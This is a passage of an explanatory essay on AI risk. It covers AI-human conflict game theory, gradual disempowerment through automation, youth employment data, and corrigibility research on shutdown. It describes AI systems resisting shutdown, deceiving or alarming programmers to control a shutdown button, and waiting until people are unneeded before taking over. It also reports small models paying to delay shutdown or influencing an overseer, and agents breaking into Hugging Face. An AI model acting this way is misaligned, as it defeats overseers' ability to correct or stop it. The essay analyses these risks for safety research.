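They do not model trade between people and a ruling AI. In their equations, once machines can do all the thinking, human work becomes a negligible part of output as computing power grows. This amounts to assuming $G$ is close to zero. People who expect coexistence have to explain why $G$ would be larger, or why $p$ and $C$ would keep the AI from attacking.

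### Giving an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could make trade the better choice for both people and AI. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ even partly from the company's, the company has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. They conclude that people and AI would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

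Their analysis uses formal game theory, but a few invented numbers can show the structure. In each cell, the first number is people's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people don't attack, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people do attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if neither attacked.

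Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler legal remedies. Threatening to punish a misbehaving AI adds little deterrence, because it already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right to stay on wouldn't help much, since people can't credibly promise to honour that right as AI becomes more capable. Such a right also creates no new value to share, so one side gains only what the other gives up.

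They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts couldn't enforce an AI's contract not to destroy humanity, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring the case. But they could enforce ordinary deals, such as a cancer cure in exchange for computing time. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of billions more deals would give each side a reason to keep the other around.

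Suppose that future trade adds 5 to each side's payoff if they keep the peace, so each gets 8. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so attacking is no longer the better choice. However, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side needs some confidence that the other will keep the peace. With these payoffs, each side does better by keeping the peace if it thinks the other has more than a 20% chance of doing the same. If trade added only 1.5, that chance would have to be more than two-thirds.

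These numbers also apply only if the two sides are about equally strong. If the AI became strong enough to get 9 by attacking, whether or not people fought back, it would attack, even though peaceful trade would still bring it 8.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein compare AI rights with the rights of corporations and countries. The comparison with corporations is only partly reassuring, because a corporation needs people to run it and buy from it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument assumes people have something valuable to offer. They think this could stay true for longer than many expect, since people might keep a comparative advantage even after AI becomes better at everything. But a small gain from trade would not be enough reason for an AI to trade with people if it could easily take what they have.

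Property rights could even speed up the change, because an AI allowed to own data centres and power stations can use its earnings to become stronger. But a moderately strong AI might have no reason to fight except the fear that people will switch it off, and legal rights could remove much of that fear. The proposal therefore looks most useful for AI systems that could do great damage but couldn't count on winning. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are "not a panacea" and see them as the groundwork for laws that would put duties on AI systems directly.

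### More than one AI

An AI with rivals could have more to lose by attacking people. While it was fighting, other AIs might seize its computers, and afterwards they might refuse to deal with it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI also can't quickly rule out one day meeting others, perhaps from distant stars, which might judge its reliability by how it treated the people who made it. Sparing people would take few resources and would help it look trustworthy.

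Another commenter replies that a superintelligence would regard people as something like rocks, which can't make or break agreements. That may not settle the question, because the outcome depends on how the other AIs regard people. Still, AI systems that want to trade safely with one another need only a rule against robbing one another. They could exclude people from that rule and divide what people own. The weaker systems might object, because a rule that protects only the strong could fail to protect them later. People would then depend on the weaker systems winning that dispute.

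Growiec and Prettner doubt that a balance between several AI systems would last. An AI can copy itself onto any suitable hardware, so a small lead in intelligence could grow until one system dominates the rest. They add that even a lasting balance would be bad for people's access to resources. One likely reason is competition. A lone AI could leave Earth's energy to people and start its other projects a little later, but an AI with rivals might fall behind if it did the same while a competitor used everything it could reach.

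### Would AI need people?

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock says he thinks AI would have no reason to get rid of people, because they are so useful to it. He points out that people already work long hours to build data centres, make chips, expand the power supply and mine rare earths. Countries compete to do this, and the labour is cheap. He also expects AI to prefer space, which is cold and dry, to a wet planet that suits people far better than machines.

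The first point is right about current AI, which still depends on people for power and repairs and would gain nothing by killing them. But an AI could need people's work without needing to trade for it. If it controlled the food supply, it could make people work for no more than they needed to survive. It would also need only the people who did useful work, who might be a small part of the population.

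An AI that would rather live in space would still need factories and launch sites on Earth to get there, so it would still have a reason to use what is nearby first.

Stock himself describes how people's usefulness could end. He doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity, but he imagines how an AI that wanted to might do it. It would wait about 100 years while people went on serving it, built robots that could do everything people do, from running factories to preparing food, and put AI in charge of transport, commerce and homes. Then the AI would switch itself off, and the world would go dark. It wouldn't need to fight, because people would by then depend on it completely.

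Besides trading forever or attacking now, a patient AI could therefore trade until it no longer needs people and then take what they have. Until then, it would behave much like an AI that meant to trade forever, so a long record of peaceful trade would be weak evidence of what it would do later. It also would not have to work in secret to become independent of people. People would probably build robots that can mine rare earths and run a chip factory anyway, because a company that could sell them would make a fortune.

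## Could people lose their economic role without any AI seeking power?

They could, if companies and governments stopped needing people and then gradually stopped serving them. This would happen if nearly all managers chose software over staff because it cost less.

In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues say large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that institutions can't run without people. A company needs staff, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even the cruellest governments needed people to carry out their orders, and eventually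 collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs.

The economy also depends on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies pay people, who use the money to buy what they want from companies. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

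### A company that has to keep up

Hammer Co., an imaginary manufacturer from CBS News, shows how this could start. Suppose a hammer costs $10 to make, including $6 in wages, and sells for $11. A rival buys robots, gets its costs down to $5 and cuts its price to $8. If the owner of Hammer Co. keeps her staff, she must either match that price and lose $2 on every hammer or lose her customers. She buys the robots, although she would rather have kept her staff.

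Next she starts handing over decisions, because her purchasing manager takes two days to approve a steel order, while the rival's AI does it in seconds and buys before the price goes up. She lets an AI place small orders, then large ones, and later asks it which products to drop. She can still refuse its advice, but she sees only the three plans it has picked.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, calls this last step agenda control. He explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that an AI without a vote can still shape a decision by choosing which options people see. People would hardly notice, because they wouldn't know what the AI had left out. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon also studied two routes that are easier to notice, in which automation removes people from a decision or AI systems in effect join the group that makes it.

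Kulveit and colleagues give more reasons why the owner would find it hard to stop. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay social security contributions for people and follow minimum wage and safety rules, while few such rules apply to AI. And if students expect AI to do the accounting soon, fewer train as accountants and fewer firms teach them. Good human accountants then become harder to find, so companies need the AI sooner.

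By this point the owner may be richer than ever. But she can't run the company without the AI, and if she took back the decisions, she would probably fall behind again.

### A government that lives on taxes

Now take a government that collects 100 in taxes, 70 from workers and 30 from companies. AI takes over most work, and tax revenue triples to 300, of which workers pay only 10. The table shows what the government would lose if either group paid a fifth less. Workers might do so because bad schools had left them less productive, and companies because they had moved data centres abroad. (All the numbers are invented.)

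| | Tax paid before AI | Tax paid after AI | Revenue lost before AI if they pay a fifth less | Revenue lost after AI if they pay a fifth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 70 | 10 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Companies | 30 | 290 | 6% | 19% |

Before AI, the government lost more money by neglecting its schools than by annoying its companies. After AI, neglecting schools costs it almost nothing. Ministers still have to win elections, but they no longer have a financial reason to care about how people are doing.

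Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, authoritarian governments needed a skilled workforce, so they invested in education. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the main reasons both countries became democracies two generations later.

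Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found a great deal of oil and it still is one. Established institutions can apparently survive a change in who pays for them. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its oil industry, its ministries and its army, and AI might replace people in all three. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both checks.

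### Why one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the government's goodwill for their income. The government would also have less need of their goodwill, since they would no longer be the ones funding it.

That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. Pensioners in many countries live largely on government payments, yet politicians are still afraid of offending them because they vote. The disagreement is about whether elections would still matter if the government no longer needed anything else from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue in form while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran the government offices.

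Companies can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A company that earns more by automating can lobby against limits on automation, and can earn even more if it succeeds.

Culture might not provide much protection either. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out with the communities that adopted them, which has limited the damage. This limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems write and pass on to one another. People may also grow attached to AI companions and oppose restrictions on them.

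Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably but control less and less of what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share their art but little influence in the states they live in. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford what they need to live. Displacement would then have become something very close to dispossession, perhaps without anyone breaking a law.

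### Companies that need only one another

In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story about where this might end. The story belongs to their category of harms that nobody in particular is responsible for. They give a real example from 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

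In a story by Critch and Russell, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. A version for engineers follows, and within a few years machines can do almost any job. Life gets better at first, because goods are cheap and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. But automated companies close deals faster with one another than with companies that employ people, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Eventually firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, forming a "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers.

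Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the web benefits people or merely placates them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen start to run out. By then people rely on these companies for basic needs, so shutting the companies down would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine. People can't agree on when or how to do it.

The story needs to better explain why shareholders, who need water like everyone else, wouldn't tell the AI to leave the water alone. A fully automated company can be just as fast if its AI does what the shareholders want. In the story, the AI systems have learned their objectives by imitating business leaders, and nobody can read those objectives or easily change them. The production web is therefore partly a story about misaligned AI, even though no AI plans a takeover.

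The harm could also happen with perfectly obedient AI. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can gain $1 million by pumping groundwater, but its pumping does $5 million of damage, spread evenly across all 1,000. A company that pumps bears only $5,000 of the damage it causes, so they all pump, and each ends up $4 million worse off. Governments have dealt with many such problems through regulation. The outcome would depend on whether governments could still regulate companies they didn't understand and couldn't do without.

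### How does this resemble instrumental convergence?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells an earlier version of the story three times, with the same ending each time. In the first, managers lose their jobs before anyone else. In the second, engineers do, and in the third, the banks automate rather than be left behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if one person is distracted and has to catch up, and different people may lead at different times.

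People could lose their economic role through a process much like instrumental convergence. A hospital charity and a hammer manufacturer have different aims, but both can achieve more with cheaper labour and faster decisions, so we can guess that both will automate.

The mechanism is different, though. Instrumental convergence depends on an agent that works out what would help it. Competition can produce the same pattern without anybody working it out, because companies that happen to use the better method grow faster. If AI-run companies have a share $s_0$ of the market at the start and grow at a rate $g_A$, while companies run by people grow at $g_H$, then after $t$ years

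$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+g_A}{1+g_H}\right)^t$$

Suppose AI-run companies start with 1% of the market and grow by 30% a year while the others grow by 2%. They would have half the market after 19 years, even if no company changed its methods. If they grew by only 10% a year, it would take 61 years. If a tax or a law removed their growth advantage at the start, their market share would stay at 1%.

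A power-seeking AI may hold back if it faces rivals as strong as itself, but strong rivals push a company to automate. They put it under more pressure than a monopoly, which can afford to keep its human managers.

The remedies therefore differ too. A machine that lets people switch it off would solve the problem of Russell's coffee robot, but it would not help the owner of Hammer Co., who can already switch off her AI and would lose her customers if she did. Critch thinks people should build AI that cares about human survival and also reduce the pressure to compete. He also notes that competition works differently across industries and has sometimes raised safety standards.

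### Would people lose only their jobs?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks unemployment would be the most visible part of a much wider loss. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), she argues that AI good enough to make people unemployable would also beat them at the other ways they get what they want, such as investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If people lost only their jobs, she would expect an enormous upheaval but probably not extinction. She finds it implausible that the losses would stop there.

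People could lose economic ground to AI systems without any theft if the AI systems earned higher returns on their investments. Suppose both begin with equal wealth, and people earn 4% a year while the AI systems earn 8%. After 50 years, people are seven times as rich as they were, but their share of all wealth has fallen from half to about 13%. They would find it increasingly hard to outbid AI for anything scarce.

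However, people can hire someone else to invest their wealth. Many heirs who know nothing about finance already do this, and people could hire an AI to earn the 8% for them. People can also vote whatever their skills, although they may need skill to avoid being persuaded to vote against their own interests. Grace's conclusion therefore depends on another of her premises, that many AI systems will act on their own behalf and have bad goals. If AI advisers served their clients faithfully, people could lose their jobs and still keep their wealth and political influence.

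Her argument falls somewhere between gradual disempowerment and a takeover by a power-seeking AI. The AI systems she describes have aims of their own, but they could achieve them through ordinary markets and politics.

### The case that people will stay in charge

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to adapt. He and Sayash Kapoor hold a view they call "AI as normal technology", that AI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but through the same slow stages as earlier inventions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) lists four stages. Models improve, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations rearrange themselves around them. He thinks the last stage will take decades and has barely begun, even in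 software.

His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first used it as a direct replacement for the steam engine, with poor results. They took about 40 years to see that electricity could deliver power anywhere in the building and to redesign factories around the assembly line.

He also thinks AI systems are less ready to replace people than their test scores suggest. His team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time and not doing irreparable damage, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

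Even a reliable system may do only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would get only one and a half times as much done. He expects more jobs to become like a crane operator's, where the machine does the heavy lifting and a person controls it. He adds that when work gets cheaper, demand for it often rises. The number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that there would soon be almost none.

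These are good reasons to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment within a few years, but weaker objections to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process. They also think AI differs from earlier inventions because it may be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones. A crane needs an operator because it can't decide where to put the load. Once a person no longer improves on the AI's decisions, a company can save money by leaving the person out.

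Narayanan argues that people can prevent this. He thinks people using AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone. He also thinks a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, however well the AI behaved, so he wants governments to prevent it instead of hoping that aligned AI will make it safe. He doesn't claim that people are sure to succeed, and he limits his framework to a future without a sharp break, such as one caused by self-improving AI.

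Such laws might not survive competition between countries. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose influence. But the story is hypothetical, and large countries might instead agree on common limits.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his view, they include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows them down. He expects protest movements and political conflict, perhaps well before AI can do everything people fear. The mere expectation that AI will replace people could cause an upheaval, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw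 their money.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. But they may be too quick to assume that resistance would fail, since its success depends heavily on timing. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have the most bargaining power before automation is far along, which is also when the danger is hardest to prove.

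### What the employment figures show so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to follow the same US companies every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could take on, divided them into five groups, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

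| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | About +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Aged 35 to 40 | +11% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | About −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25 in the three least exposed groups | About +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups | About −11% |

There is no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But young people's employment in exposed occupations is at 89% of its old level, 19% lower than it would be if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

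The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) compares the 19% with 13% from the year before, but the two figures were calculated differently. On the same measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. Employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education levels of workers in each occupation. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which has relatively few small firms and includes only companies that lasted the whole period.

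Other explanations also fit the data poorly. If high interest rates were the cause, for example, the gap should probably have stopped growing once rates peaked, but it kept widening into 2026. The gap also remains when technology companies are excluded. US Census Bureau data show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is rather early for ChatGPT to be the cause, since it came out near the end of that year. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that several prominent studies use the same basic method of comparing occupations by their exposure to AI. The studies may therefore share that method's weaknesses.

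An Indian analysis, Mint's opinion piece *AI-driven job displacement*, finds a similar pattern in official payroll data from April 2020 to June 2025. After ChatGPT's release, net payroll additions in industries highly exposed to AI rose by nearly 70% for workers aged 29 to 35, but by only 9.3% for those aged 22 to 25. This analysis is cruder because it classifies whole industries rather than occupations, so a bank's drivers count as highly exposed.

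AI use has spread much faster than any job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 that found nearly half of US workers were using AI. But a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, so such figures are weak evidence of how many decisions people have handed over to AI.

If AI is causing the hiring gap, the gap might be an early example of what Kulveit and colleagues expect when employers stop investing in human skills. Experienced workers have practical knowledge that AI can't easily copy, but they gained it in junior jobs. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money now but may have too few experts in 15 years, which would give it another reason to rely on AI. But Narayanan could interpret the same figures as the early, uneven stage of a long adjustment, before new kinds of junior work have appeared.

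None of these studies can show which of the two views is right, because the long-run claim is about what institutions will do once they no longer need people, and today they still need them. High wages and total employment wouldn't refute the claim, since in some economic models wages rise until shortly before they collapse. If unemployment rose, that wouldn't prove it, because people could lose their jobs and still control their governments.

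A better test would measure who makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation. Even these measures would need careful interpretation. If managers rejected one recommendation in five this year and one in a thousand ten years from now, they might have lost control, or the recommendations might have improved.

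## Can AI be built without these subgoals?

These subgoals can be partly avoided. Researchers have worked out in theory how to design an agent with no reason to resist shutdown, and training has moved some small language models towards one of the designs. Most of this work concerns shutdown, and it does much less to stop an agent from gathering resources, which is the subgoal that could harm people who never try to shut the agent down.

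### An AI that is unsure what people want

Russell's coffee robot disables its off-switch because it takes for granted that fetching the coffee is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U_a$ to her. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0 to her), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

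Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old tree. Felling it is worth +10 to the owner if she wants more light and −10 if she loves the tree, and the robot estimates that the two are equally likely. Cutting the tree down without asking is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. If the robot asks, half the time she wants the tree gone and it gets +10, and half the time she switches it off and it gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 5 on average, and the robot would lose those 5 points by disabling the switch.

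In general, if the person never makes a mistake, the robot's gain from letting her decide is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U_a, 0)] - \max(E[U_a], 0)$$

This is never negative. It is the value of information again, since her decision tells the robot whether the action is good or bad.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can become a loss if she makes mistakes. The last column below assumes that she is equally likely to make the wrong choice whether the action is good or bad.

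| Chance that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of letting her decide | Gain | Letting her decide pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% of the time |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never pays |

The robot defers only if the person who can switch it off is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring, and it does better by disabling the switch if there is any chance that the person would stop it. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of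 human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its own judgement gets less done. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her use of the switch. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch first, learn more, and then decide for itself.

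The larger difficulty is that the robot must already be trying to do what the person wants. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and leave it to find out how. This AI is uncertain about the wrong thing. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

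### Why a reward for shutting down backfires

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. Such an AI lets them switch it off or alter it, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports that they are broken, and keeps itself correctable as it changes. Programmers can stop and rewrite today's software without its cooperation, so it needs none of these properties.

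"Corrigibility" considers only a shutdown button, to keep the problem manageable. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Until the button is pressed, the agent should do its normal job well.

The obvious solution is to reward the agent for shutting down when told to. In one model, the agent takes an action, sees whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then takes a final action. If they don't press it, the agent gets the value of its normal work. If they do, it gets a reward $c$ for shutting down and less for anything else.

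Soares and colleagues prove that the agent may try to prevent the button press if $c$ is too low and to cause it if $c$ is too high. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Either takes effort, which lowers the value of its work to 95 if nobody presses the button.

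| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 | Prevent |
| 80 | 90 | 93.5 | 81.5 | Prevent |
| 95 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 | Leave alone |
| 120 | 110 | 97.5 | 117.5 | Cause |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between about 89 and 101. If the penalty for interfering were 1 instead of 5, the range would shrink to between about 98 and 100. The last row is dangerous as well as useless, because an agent that can't press the button itself might do something terrible to make the programmers press it.

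Adding a penalty for deception doesn't help much either, according to Soares and colleagues. The agent would still gain by misleading the programmers, so it would look for ways that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

A method called utility indifference gives an agent that is shut down the same reward it would have got by carrying on, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button also has little reason to keep it working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore also asks for an AI that wants the button to survive even when it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

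In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Pamela Robinson accept the last row of the table and try to make use of it. They argue that an AI whose final goal is to be shut down would, if it escaped human control, shut itself down instead of harming anybody, which would also warn its makers of what it can do. They consider the danger that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this is not so serious.

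Thorstad thinks the shutdown problem looks harder than it is because the models leave out the request to shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he describes his dog, which prefers to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that continuing might be disastrous. This is a good reply if the AI cares what people want or shares their idea of a disaster. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the request only that somebody was about to interfere with its paperclip production, and that is the kind of AI people would most need to be able to shut down.

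### An AI that doesn't mind how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if the AI's other goals are bad. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent that likes paperclips prefers a ten-day run with 50 clips to a ten-day run with 40. But it has no preference between any ten-day run and any eleven-day run, however many clips each contains.

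On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No scoring system can represent those choices, because the two kinds of mint would need different scores and pistachio would have to match both. The theorems that make the shutdown problem look so hard don't apply to an agent that chooses like this, because they assume that agents can always rank their options or are exactly indifferent between them.

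In Thornley's main example, people want to switch off an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Resisting takes effort that could have made one more paperclip, but it makes the AI more likely to keep running for longer.

| | Early shutdown | Later shutdown | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (90% chance) | 3 clips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (10% chance) | 2 clips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

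An ordinary paperclip maximiser would make 1.2 clips on average if it allowed shutdown and 1.8 if it resisted, so it resists. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives 1 clip instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes later, so the agent allows it. Thornley proves that POST, together with some conditions he expects any competent agent to meet, implies a property he calls neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

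Thornley argues that a POST agent would always allow shutdown, even though it chooses at random between lives of different lengths, because a real agent can never be sure when it will be shut down. Allowing and resisting shutdown both leave some chance of each length, so the agent compares them as in the table. Someone could also try to exploit the agent's incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but developers only need an agent that can do it.

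He expects POST to be easier to train than obedience because the length of a run is easy to measure, while whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated facts about what people want. For example, an AI is allowed to stay on by pleasing its user but not by manipulating her.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Thornley and his co-authors train these agents by having them repeat the same task many times without remembering their earlier attempts. The more often an agent has chosen a particular length, the less reward it gets for choosing it again. The agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths because it doesn't remember its last choice, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then doing as well as possible within it.

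In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first showed that this works for simple agents collecting coins on a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to neural networks on the grid and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The language models chose between descriptions of four options: a short run and a long run, each in a good and a bad version. Qwen chose a long run 99.5% of the time before training and 49% of the time afterwards, and it still almost never picked a bad version.

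The more important test used a kind of question that the models had not been trained on. In these questions, the models could give up some of their score to make a later shutdown more likely, as the paperclip AI could.

| Model | Chance of paying to delay shutdown, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% |

The training therefore carried over only partly to a new kind of choice. A fully neutral model would be at 0%. If the models always gave their most likely answer, they would almost never delay shutdown, but people often run language models with some randomness. The training also had a cruder effect on Llama than intended, making it less likely to delay shutdown even when a delay would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep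 it running, and training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

These were written questions with labelled answers. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on an agent that runs for days and could actually disable something. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* names more complex agents and environments as the next step.

Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance, which he calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent could collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button to get a longer run and collect 100. An ordinary agent would always press the button and get 100 coins, while a POST agent would press it half the time and average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues report that their agents did 11% to 18% better than ordinary ones on new grids, but they scored each agent only against the best it could do in the length of run it had chosen. They acknowledge that this isn't what people usually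 mean by usefulness. The tax would probably be small where people can extend a run themselves, and larger for a machine that has to keep itself running, such as a probe on the seabed.

The guarantee also covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. A neutral agent may still take actions that make it harder to stop if those actions help at every possible run length. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that such an agent would create helper agents if they looked useful enough. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that people would probably notice them because the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them from those who might shut it down.

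A paperclip-making AI that is neutral about being shut down still has an incentive to acquire resources such as steel, because more steel means more clips however long it runs. Neutrality would let people switch the machine off once they saw it taking steel, which would be a great improvement, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to take the steel.

### Smaller goals and shorter jobs

A simpler way to weaken both subgoals is to give the AI less to gain from them. Suppose a company wants 500 reports a month, and the AI places no value on a 501st. If it has a 99% chance of finishing them on its current computers, seizing every computer in the country can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. Even a 2% chance that people would catch it and stop the work would outweigh that gain.

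Capping the goal this way removes the open-ended demand for resources, but only if the AI can reach the cap by permitted means. The agents that broke into Hugging Face each needed only a passing score, a very limited goal, but many couldn't get one without outside help. A cap also costs the company the money it could have earned from more reports, so it will be tempted to raise the cap as soon as it can sell them.

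A short time horizon mainly weakens the motive for staying in operation, since an agent with a two-day job has little to lose by being shut down. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem also assumes a patient agent. A 2022 proposal by the researcher Dalrymple would go further and make the AI prefer to shut down after a set period.

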